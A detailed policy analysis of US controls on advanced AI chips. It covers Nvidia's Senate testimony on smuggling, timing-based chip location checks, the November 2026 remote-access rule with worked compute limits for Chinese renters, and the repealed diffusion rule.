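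On December 3, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it" (Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*). He said the diversion happened far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer", and denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold to anyone diverting chips. He also said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

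The testimony was a clear change from May 2025, when Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* records that he told senators he had learned of the government's investigation of Megaspeed sometime in 2024. The investigation did not prove diversion, but it was a reason for more caution. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025, and Huang said he found out only later. Members of two House committees said Teter's private testimony contradicted Huang's, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

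### Why the government relied on the seller

The Commerce Department opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024 but did not ask for Nvidia's sales records until May 2025. In the audit that followed, Nvidia itself counted the chips it had sold. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the "extremely constrained resources" of BIS make a crackdown on smuggling almost impossible. Each physical inspection requires officials, travel and the cooperation of a foreign government, and the chips can be moved within weeks of the visit.

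Money may not be the only problem. According to Hendrix, Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the hearing that the Commerce Department had reportedly muzzled the officials investigating Megaspeed. The Justice Department has since taken over the investigation. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear on December 17.

### How a response time limits a chip's distance

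Location verification would let the government check many chips without sending anyone. The common proposal uses a secret digital key stored in the chip. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2, or *d = v × t ÷ 2*

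Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose that a buyer says its chips are in Johor, Malaysia, and a landmark server across the strait in Singapore gets a signed answer after 6 milliseconds:

*d* = 200 × 6 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometers

Even if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometers per millisecond, the chip could be at most 900 kilometers away. Hainan, the nearest part of China apart from some disputed reefs, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. An answer from there would take at least 20 milliseconds through fiber and at least 13 by any route, so the chip cannot be in Hainan. Forwarding the question to a chip in China would not help a smuggler, because the detour adds time.

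A slow reply reveals very little about where a chip is. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometers away by fiber, a range that includes southern China, or it could be in Johor behind a congested network. The test can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but not that it has been smuggled in. It works best with landmark servers close to the data center. In Hanoi, roughly 130 kilometers from the Chinese border, only a reply within 1.3 milliseconds would rule out China, assuming the signal travels by fiber.

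### What a location check cannot show

A location check covers only the hardware, so a chip in Johor passes even if all its users are in Beijing. The check also doesn't show whether the chip is training a model or serving one. If a chip doesn't respond, someone still has to check in person, because it may be in China but may also be broken, switched off or still in a warehouse, as Nvidia said some of Megaspeed's chips were.

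The check also depends on the key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. They say governments could instead use physical inspection immediately, with chip counts and security cameras. Chips like Nvidia's H100 can already prove their identity cryptographically, but Scher and Thiergart think reliable location checks would probably need better protection against tampering.

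Other proposals would control what a chip does. In one design, small circuits spread across the processor hold an allowance of computation that runs down with use, so a smuggled chip would stop working unless someone with authority renewed the allowance. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that 10,000 such circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. But nobody has built a working prototype, and by one estimate development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. Counters already on the chip could be used sooner to record its activity, but Ansari considers them the weakest option because owners can access them through the chip's firmware.

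### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

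Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to attach the measure to the annual defense bill. Congress has not yet passed that bill, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. The Trump administration had not endorsed the chip measures as of November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

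Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses server data and communication delays to estimate where chips are. On November 30, the company announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to install it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is less than 2 percent of the 5.9 million chips Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026 alone. Nvidia also plans inspections after delivery but has not said what happens to customers that fail to comply.

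### Objections and replies

Nvidia now advertises a chip-tracking tool, which weakens an earlier objection by an industry group that includes Nvidia that such tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. But the tool is software that willing customers install, and it has not been tested against a determined smuggler. Ansari suggests judging tracking mechanisms by whether they reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip can resist every attack. By that standard, a check would still be useful if smugglers could defeat it only by opening thousands of chips.

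Any new function can also have security flaws, and the possible harm depends on what the function can do. An attacker who broke a simple location check might learn roughly where a chip is or fake its responses. An attacker who took over a remote off switch could shut down a hospital's or a bank's data center. This is a good reason to keep location checks separate from any power to disable a chip.

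Cost is a weaker objection to location checks, because they need some ordinary servers and a signature that recent chips can already produce. Designs that inspect all data entering and leaving a processor could slow it down, and Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of the slowdown.

Foreign buyers may still distrust hardware that reports to the US government. Scher and Thiergart point out that a chip could reveal only its general location, which a licensed buyer has usually already declared. Chinese officials suspected hidden vulnerabilities in the H200 before any law required tracking, so dropping the requirement would probably not end their distrust. Buyers outside China have few alternatives for now, because Huawei cannot fill even its Chinese orders.

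## Renting chips abroad: the November 2026 remote-access rule

Chinese AI companies probably get more computing power from chips they rent abroad than from any other source. According to ChinaTalk's figures, rented chips equal about a million H100s, or 36 percent of China's total. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies understood American export rules to allow such rentals. Since November 19, 2026, supplying Chinese companies from a foreign data center has required an American license if they get more computing power than about 758 H100s provide. The limit makes it hard to train a new flagship model abroad, but it is a weaker barrier to running an existing one. It also does not stop companies elsewhere from running Chinese models for their own customers.

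### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

In January 2009, BIS advised that a company providing computing capacity over a network was not exporting anything, and it repeated this in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The advice still applied when the United States restricted chip sales in 2022, and some Chinese companies were soon renting chips they could not buy. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions iFlytek, which got access to Nvidia's A100 through cloud providers and other third parties.

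The October 2023 rule required a license for chips going anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. It did not expressly state whether a chip in a Malaysian company's data center was "for" the Chinese company that rented it (National Law Review, 2026). Most of the industry assumed that it was not. A Malaysian company could buy Blackwell chips without a license and rent them to a Chinese developer that could not lawfully buy any. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's largest importers of advanced chips, although part of what they imported probably went on to China illegally.

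BIS gave mixed guidance on this trade. On May 31, 2026, it confirmed that the 2023 requirement applied to Chinese companies wherever they operated, but assured bona fide data center operators that they did not have to stop, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that could not import the chips.

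Moonshot depends on rented chips more than most developers do. It rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. It has recently stepped up its search in Europe, where it was reportedly looking for 8,000 or more Blackwell GPUs, mainly for inference. If they were all B300s, 8,000 could run 1,000 copies of Kimi K3 at the minimum of eight chips each, or 125 copies at the 64 chips Moonshot recommends.

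### What the rule requires

BIS described the aim in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The rule does this by controlling the hardware. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers controlled chips, or servers containing them, needs a license if they know that the data center receiving them gives or will give covered companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". That is the total processing performance of all the chips concerned:

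aggregate TPP = number of chips × TPP of each chip

The totals for different types of chip are added together. The data center can be in any foreign country, so a sale to a cloud company with a large Chinese customer needs a license whether the company is German or Malaysian.

A transfer usually means that goods change hands within a foreign country, but under this rule a change of use also counts. For example, a data center might buy chips for European customers and later rent them to a Chinese company above the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this change requires permission even though the chips have not moved, and even if their current owner took no part in the original export.

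**Linked data centers.** The rule adds up the chips in data centers that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if they are connected only digitally. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad notes in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that two sites do not count as linked merely because they have the same owner. It also finds the rule unclear on whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of a data center's covered customers together. For example, three Chinese startups that each rented 300 H100s would be well below the limit separately but above it together.

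**Covered companies.** As under the 2023 rule, a company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Having a Chinese founder or Chinese staff does not by itself make a company Chinese under this test. Holland & Knight quote a passage from the rule's introduction that also covers access for a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

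Under the rule, "knowledge" includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable, so a server maker cannot protect itself by asking no questions. It has to obtain the data center's checks on its customers, including whether anyone based in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that sellers that do not need a license must still warn buyers that a later change of use may require one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that many existing contracts may not give suppliers the right to demand so much information.

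**Recommender systems.** Computing power does not need a license under the new control if a company uses it only for a commercial system that ranks, filters or suggests products or content. This exclusion requires a report to BIS. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) describes it as limited to non-generative systems, so it could cover software that chooses the next video in an app but not a chatbot that recommends videos. A cluster that ran both would lose the exclusion, because the rule requires exclusive use.

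A separate license requirement covers controlled chips sent to or moved within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It has no minimum size, and it applies even if none of the data center's customers are Chinese. American-owned recipients are exempt as long as the exporter files monthly reports on the parties, the destination and the number and type of chips, according to National Law Review (2026). Amazon can therefore keep equipping a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. BIS can add more countries. It has also said it may impose import restrictions or new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

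Data centers that already provided covered companies with more than the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. They must have the license by then, not just have applied, according to AnJie Broad. BIS published further guidance on December 1, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), and will decide each application case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that Chinese companies face when they try to buy chips for their own data centers abroad, but BIS has not yet shown how lenient it will be in practice.

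### How much a company can rent without a license

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them stay below the limit and 758 exceed it. The corresponding numbers for the B300, with a TPP of about 54,000, are 222 and 223. The table shows the most a covered company could use at one data center or group of linked ones, and how many copies of Kimi K3 the chips could hold at the minimum size for each type:

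| Accelerator | Most below the limit | Total memory | Total memory bandwidth | Copies of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 757 | 61 TB | 2,540 TB/s | 23 |
| H200 | 757 | 107 TB | 3,630 TB/s | 23 |
| B300 | 222 | 64 TB | 1,780 TB/s | 27 |

The 27 copies on B300s would need 27 servers with eight chips each. If each server ran the 48 coding sessions that LMSYS achieved, together they could support about 1,300 agents at once. K3 is more efficient to serve on groups of 64 chips, but 222 chips are enough for only three copies in such groups, with 30 chips left over. Large linked machines would still be better for a busy service. Three of Nvidia's GB300 racks contain 216 GPUs, just below the limit, and could run about 12,400 agents at the 57.5 agents per GPU that Wccftech reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

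That is a useful service for a business with a few thousand customers, but it is far too small for Moonshot. If the 8,000 GPUs Moonshot was reportedly looking for were B300s, their aggregate TPP would be 432 million, which is 36 times the limit.

The limit also favors older chips for inference, because TPP leaves out memory. A Chinese company could rent either 757 H200s or 222 B300s under the limit, and the H200s would have twice the total memory bandwidth and two-thirds more memory. They would lack the fast links of Nvidia's newest racks, which matter greatly for large mixture-of-experts models. But for a model small enough to fit on one server, the H200s could generate more text than the B300s without a license.

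Training is much harder under the limit. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic at six operations per active parameter per token of training text. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and learned from 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

If 222 B300s sustained 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, they would perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the training run would take around 280 days. Kimi K3 has more than twice as many active parameters, so training it on the same amount of text would take about 20 months. That is too slow for a developer that releases a major model every six months. The developer could still fine-tune a finished model, which takes far less computing. LMSYS's twelve-hour training run on K3, for example, used only 64 GB300s.

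### Could a company split its chips among several sites?

Copies of a finished model do not need to communicate with each other, so a company could send the weights to many unconnected data centers and use up to 222 B300s at each. It would need 37 sites to use 8,000 chips. This would not work for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites for that purpose would make them linked data centers.

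Even an inference service would be awkward to run this way. Cloud companies normally send each request to whichever site has room, but balancing workloads between sites is one of the things that make them "linked". Moonshot could instead give each site its own customers, for example by country, but some sites would then have idle chips while customers at others waited.

A second rule creates a bigger obstacle. BIS now interprets its 2023 rule to require a license whenever a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data center, defined as using more than 50 percent of its total computing power. The rule has no minimum size, so it would cover even a small site that Moonshot rented for itself. To avoid this requirement, Moonshot would have to leave at least half of each site's capacity for other customers, so renting 8,000 B300s would require data centers with at least 16,000 in total.

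BIS can also notify an individual supplier that a shipment needs a license because it poses an unacceptable risk. It could use this power if it noticed an obvious attempt to stay just below the limit. A modest service split among a few data centers might well go unnoticed or be lawful, but replacing 8,000 GPUs this way would be very hard.

### American data centers and other companies' customers

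The rule does not cover chips in the United States. A chip in a Texas data center has not been exported, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. Under this rule, Moonshot could rent all 8,000 GPUs in Texas. This makes some sense because American officials can inspect a data center or obtain its records much more easily in Texas than in Johor. American cloud companies may also refuse such a customer for fear of later sanctions, and they have plenty of other customers waiting for chips.

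The rule also does not stop a non-Chinese company from running Chinese open weights for its own non-Chinese customers, because the control depends on who receives the computing power, regardless of who developed the model. If a German host runs Kimi K3 for German businesses, for example, no Chinese company gets access to the chips.

Moonshot's revenue-sharing agreements make this slightly less certain. BIS interprets "for" broadly, so a host that pays Moonshot a share of its income could arguably count as running the chips partly "for" Moonshot. But the examples that law firms quote from the rule all involve Chinese companies that buy chips, use computing power or receive models, not companies that only collect a license fee. These hosts therefore probably do not need a license from BIS, although a cautious one might ask the agency to confirm this.

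The rule can apply when the customer using an AI model is a Chinese company. A foreign data center whose tenant supplies a model to a Chinese bank may be providing computing power "for" the bank, even if the tenant and the model are both American. The rule can therefore restrict a Chinese company's use of Claude or GPT through a foreign data center while leaving a German company free to use Kimi, a Chinese model.

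The rule also does not cover chips below the thresholds in entry 3A090, though AnJie Broad says people often assume it covers every AI chip. The H20 is exempt, for example, so a Chinese company could in principle rent thousands of H20s abroad, but few foreign data centers are likely to have many.

These gaps give Moonshot another reason to release its weights, because an outside host needs no license to serve a user outside the covered countries. But Moonshot cannot use that host's chips to train its next model.

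### Is a rented chip safer than a sold one?

The United States has licensed ten Chinese companies to buy 75,000 H200s each, about 99 times as many as such a company can rent at one foreign data center without a license. Approving large chip sales to China while restricting rentals in Malaysia may seem inconsistent, since a supplier can cut off a customer who rents chips but not one who has bought them.

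If a Chinese company runs its customer service on rented chips in a foreign data center, the service stops as soon as the company loses access. If it trains a model there, though, it can copy the finished weights to China and keep using them. Rental therefore gives the United States a good deal of control over inference but much less over training, unless it cuts off access before the training run is finished.

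Renting also gave Chinese companies access to better chips. Under the January 2026 sales policy, they could buy chips only up to roughly the level of the H200, while data centers in Southeast Asia could offer Blackwells, which have more than twice the arithmetic performance. Chips in a rented data center can also end up in China, and officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's did.

The argument for a strict rule is therefore stronger for training than for inference, but the rule sets the same limit of 12 million for both. BIS could distinguish between them when it reviews licenses, for instance by allowing a Chinese company to serve foreign customers but not to train a new model. Data centers would then have to monitor what their tenants do with the chips, which many bare-server hosts do not currently see.

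### Delays at Moonshot and Z.ai

Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It had not done so by November 26, and sources told Reuters that the new rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

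Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so the usual schedule would put K4 around January 2027. A source familiar with the company's operations now thinks K4 could slip to about the middle of 2027. The source said capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall.

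The rule cannot explain all of this, because it was only a week old when Reuters reported that GLM-5.5 was late, and existing data centers still had almost three months to get licenses. One source said the delay was partly because American companies had become better at preventing unauthorized distillation of their models. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai. Another source told Reuters that Moonshot had since turned to models from Google and Meta. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance, which it credits to changes in the model's architecture.

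Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the limits on remote access to delay new flagship models, because pretraining, the initial training on text, takes most of the computing power. He expects anti-distillation measures to have a more immediate effect on the smaller updates that companies release between flagships, because post-training often relies on another model's answers.

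This fits K4 well, because losing overseas chips would directly affect its pretraining and the model is not due until 2027. For GLM-5.5, distillation measures better explain the missed November date, though the chip rule may cause some of the delay from now on. It is hard to be more precise because the evidence comes from a few anonymous people, and large training runs often fall behind schedule for ordinary technical reasons.

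The rule has had clearer effects on contracts and shipments. Moonshot canceled a $150 million Indonesian deal. At the spring spot price of $4.95 an hour for a B200, that sum would have rented about 3,460 chips for a year, with roughly ten times the permitted aggregate TPP. The contract's actual hourly price and length may have been quite different. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

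The rule may hurt other Chinese developers less. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers too, but Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. Chan expects American models to extend their lead in the near term. In the longer term, Chinese developers that learn to train on domestic chips would be less affected by another American rule.

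### Did BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology, but it does not expressly mention remote access. WilmerHale writes that the new rule appears to extend BIS's authority to a service that foreign companies provide outside the United States, contrary to the agency's long-standing advice. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

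The government can reply that it is still regulating chips. American regulations already restrict what foreign buyers may do with controlled goods, for example by prohibiting their use in weapons programs. On this view, a data center that starts renting its chips to a Chinese company is putting them to a new use, and BIS can require permission for it as it can for other prohibited uses. But the chip does the same calculations in the same room whoever rents it. Only the recipient of the service has changed, and BIS had told companies since 2009 that providing the service was not an export.

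BIS's announcement said, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all. The disagreement does not make the rule invalid, but it may affect how willingly BIS defends and enforces it.

BIS's claim about what the 2023 requirement already covered is harder to defend. In the introduction to the new rule, BIS says the requirement "is not, and has never been limited" to cases in which a Chinese company receives the chips. It says chips were already "for" a Chinese company if that company was the direct or indirect purchaser, or the exclusive or primary remote user of the data center's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

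The wording gives BIS some support. "For" is broader than "to", and if a company builds a data center solely to serve ByteDance, it is natural to say the chips are for ByteDance. The 50 percent test is harder to find in the text, because "for" doesn't imply any particular threshold. BIS had also said publicly that computing services were not exports, and a company could reasonably have relied on that when it signed a contract in 2024. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

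Congressional supporters of the new rule have not helped BIS's argument. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as closing "dangerous export control loopholes". If renting was a loophole, it was presumably legal. A press statement has little legal weight, but this one reflects a common belief that the old rules allowed renting.

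The dispute over 2023 could matter more to a data center than the one over the new rule. An operator can apply for a license before February or drop its Chinese customers, but it cannot change who used its chips two years ago. If it reports itself, it may confess to something a court would have found lawful. Lenders also have to consider the risk, since Dechert warns that the licensing requirements could reduce both a data center's revenue and the value of the equipment that secures its loans.

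### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle much of the argument by passing the Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Representative Michael Lawler. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports, reexports and transfers. It would also let BIS issue licenses and impose penalties, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, and the Senate has its own version, S. 3519.

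The bill could reach further than the November rule. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that it would cover foreigners' remote access to controlled items over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology reads this as including some access to computers in the United States, which the November rule leaves out. Giving BIS clear authority over future rentals would not necessarily validate its interpretation of the 2023 rule, because opponents could argue that Congress would not have needed to grant a power BIS already had.

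The Remote Access Security Act was still a proposal when WilmerHale wrote about it on November 18. The annual defense bill is one way to pass such measures quickly, and lawmakers have agreed to use it for the Chip Security Act, but that agreement does not determine whether the Remote Access Security Act will pass. If the outgoing Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January, supporters will have to reintroduce it, and a data center that challenges the November rule will be able to argue that BIS sought this power from Congress and did not get it.

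## Allocating chips by country: the diffusion rule and the Gulf agreements

The remote-access rule of November 2026 also repealed the much broader Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025, a week before it left office. The diffusion rule would have limited most countries to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027 and required a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it and instead negotiated with individual governments. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gained the most from this approach. Since July 2026, two Emirati companies have been free to buy any number of American accelerators without a license, at least until April 2027.

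### Three groups of countries

According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials wanted the rule because they feared that advanced models would help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and would support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. They also expected large benefits for health and education if trusted operators ran the models securely.

The rule therefore required a license to send the strongest accelerators anywhere in the world, but the terms depended on the country. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the legal text in a database of AI laws, lists 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. An exception let companies based in those countries import chips almost without restriction. License applications for exports to China, Russia and the other arms-embargoed countries still faced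 a presumption of denial.

Most of the world fell into a middle group. BIS would normally approve licenses for each of these countries until it had received chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, and would refuse them after that. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement to align its efforts on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

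An exception for small orders let a company in the middle group receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. These orders did not count toward the national cap, which covered only licensed chips. In *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought the exception was too generous for research and small businesses. They also warned that a buyer could set up shell companies to collect more chips. Thirty shell companies could have imported as much as a national cap allowed within a year. They proposed starting the limit at about 300 H100s instead.

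### What a national cap would buy

Dividing the cap by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips a country could import:

H100: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

B300: 790,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 14,600

The table converts the rule's main limits into B300s and serving capacity. The calculations use the same assumptions as before: eight B300s for each copy of Kimi K3 and 57.5 coding agents per GPU for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last row covers middle-group companies that BIS had approved as trusted operators.

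| Limit | TPP | B300s | Copies of Kimi K3 | Agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 million | 498 | 62 | 29,000 |
| National cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 14,600 | 1,800 | 840,000 |
| Approved local operator, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 79,100 | 9,900 | 4.5 million |

A capped country could therefore have served a near-frontier model on a large scale, but every country in the group had the same cap, so Switzerland could have run one agent for every 11 people and India one for every 1,700. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the cap left most countries enough room for much of their commercial use, but that India would reach it quickly.

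Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points out that weaker chips such as the H20 did not count toward the cap. A country that mainly wanted to run chatbots could have imported any number of H20s on top of its capped chips, so the cap restricted training much more than inference.

### Conditions for trusted operators

Large cloud companies could apply to become "validated end users", operators that BIS approved in advance and whose chips did not count against the host country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A company from the United States or a close ally needed only one approval to build throughout the middle group. In return, it had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one other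 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

These limits still allowed very large data centers. Google had roughly 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates. It could have put 280,000 of them in Malaysia, more than five times Malaysia's own cap. The rule therefore restricted a country's own companies far more than it restricted the computing power on its territory.

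Companies from the middle group could apply for a separate approval in each country where they operated. Their allowance per country would rise from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that BIS set these limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

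Approved operators had to stop relying on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, screen their staff and report their chips to BIS twice a year. Their server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed a round-the-clock patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Applicants from the middle group also had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country, for example by timing responses from nearby servers.

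The rule required approved operators to get permission before training a controlled model outside the allied countries or for a customer from outside them. But it expressly allowed them to sell access to models and rent out chips for inference.

### A license for closed weights

The diffusion rule also required a license to export the weights of closed models whose training took 10^26 operations or more. Gibson Dunn notes that BIS considered evasion an even greater risk for weights than for chips, because anyone with a copy can send it around the world instantly. Winter-Levy (2025) writes in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* that no model met the threshold at the time.

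BIS would normally deny such weights to companies based outside the allied group. American and allied companies could store the weights in the middle group's countries, but only in facilities that were run by American or allied companies and met strict security standards. They had to keep the weights on dedicated storage devices and limit how fast data could leave those devices. Any connection fast enough to leak the whole model within six months had to go through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a file the size of Kimi K3's, this would apply to any connection faster than about 100 kilobytes per second.

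The control also applied to closed models that foreign developers trained on American-controlled chips. Gibson Dunn doubted that all these developers would learn of the requirement or accept it.

BIS exempted published model weights. A license requirement can do very little once anyone can download the file. The exemption also covered closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model. This threshold could rise as open models improved, so that companies would not need a license to export a model no better than those already available for free.

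A threshold of 10^26 training operations might have worked badly by 2026. If Kimi K3 was trained on as much text as DeepSeek V4-Pro, its initial training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. A less efficient developer could have used 10^26 operations to train a weaker closed model, and would still have needed a license to export it.

### Why control both

The diffusion rule was the only American rule to restrict weights and chips together. Its designers assumed that neither control would work well alone. A country with plenty of chips could train its own models or run stolen ones for millions of users. If frontier weights leaked, a small group could run them on a few rented servers, even if the United States tightly limited large clusters. BIS therefore wanted to keep closed weights in guarded buildings and to keep most of the largest clusters in the United States and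 allied countries. Everyone else could use the models through an API without having the weights.

This plan also assumed that open models would stay far enough behind closed ones to make guarding the closed weights worthwhile. By 2026, the best open models trailed the closed frontier by an average of only four months. Keeping closed weights secret would still have protected the newest capabilities briefly, but the plan would have had to rely mainly on its chip limits.

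The caps would not have stopped every country in the middle group from training its own powerful model. A country that put its whole cap of B300s into one cluster and ran them at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed could perform 10^26 operations in about six weeks. It would have fallen behind only because the leading companies kept building larger clusters.

### Objections from chipmakers and capped countries

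Oracle called the rule "by far history's worst government technology idea", and Nvidia lobbied hard against it. Both companies stood to lose sales, but they also argued that the restrictions would drive countries to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the rule gave 120 nations the message that they could not count on the United States for AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

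The choice of allies caused particular resentment. It left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32, including Poland and Portugal. A Polish company would have faced a cap on American chips that its German competitors did not, even though both countries belong to the EU's single market. The European Commission said the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy largely agreed, and proposed adding Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole EU to the favored group.

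The Biden administration replied that China could not take over the market because it had too few chips to export. Winter-Levy noted that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centers abroad with its own advanced chips. The administration's reply held up well, because nearly two years later Huawei still could not make enough chips for its Chinese customers.

The administration's answer to the same objection was weaker for models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that exempting published weights gave capped countries a reason to build on open models, and that this would help China if Chinese companies released the best ones. In 2026, companies around the world could run Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 on American accelerators, so Chinese companies had won users abroad without exporting any chips.

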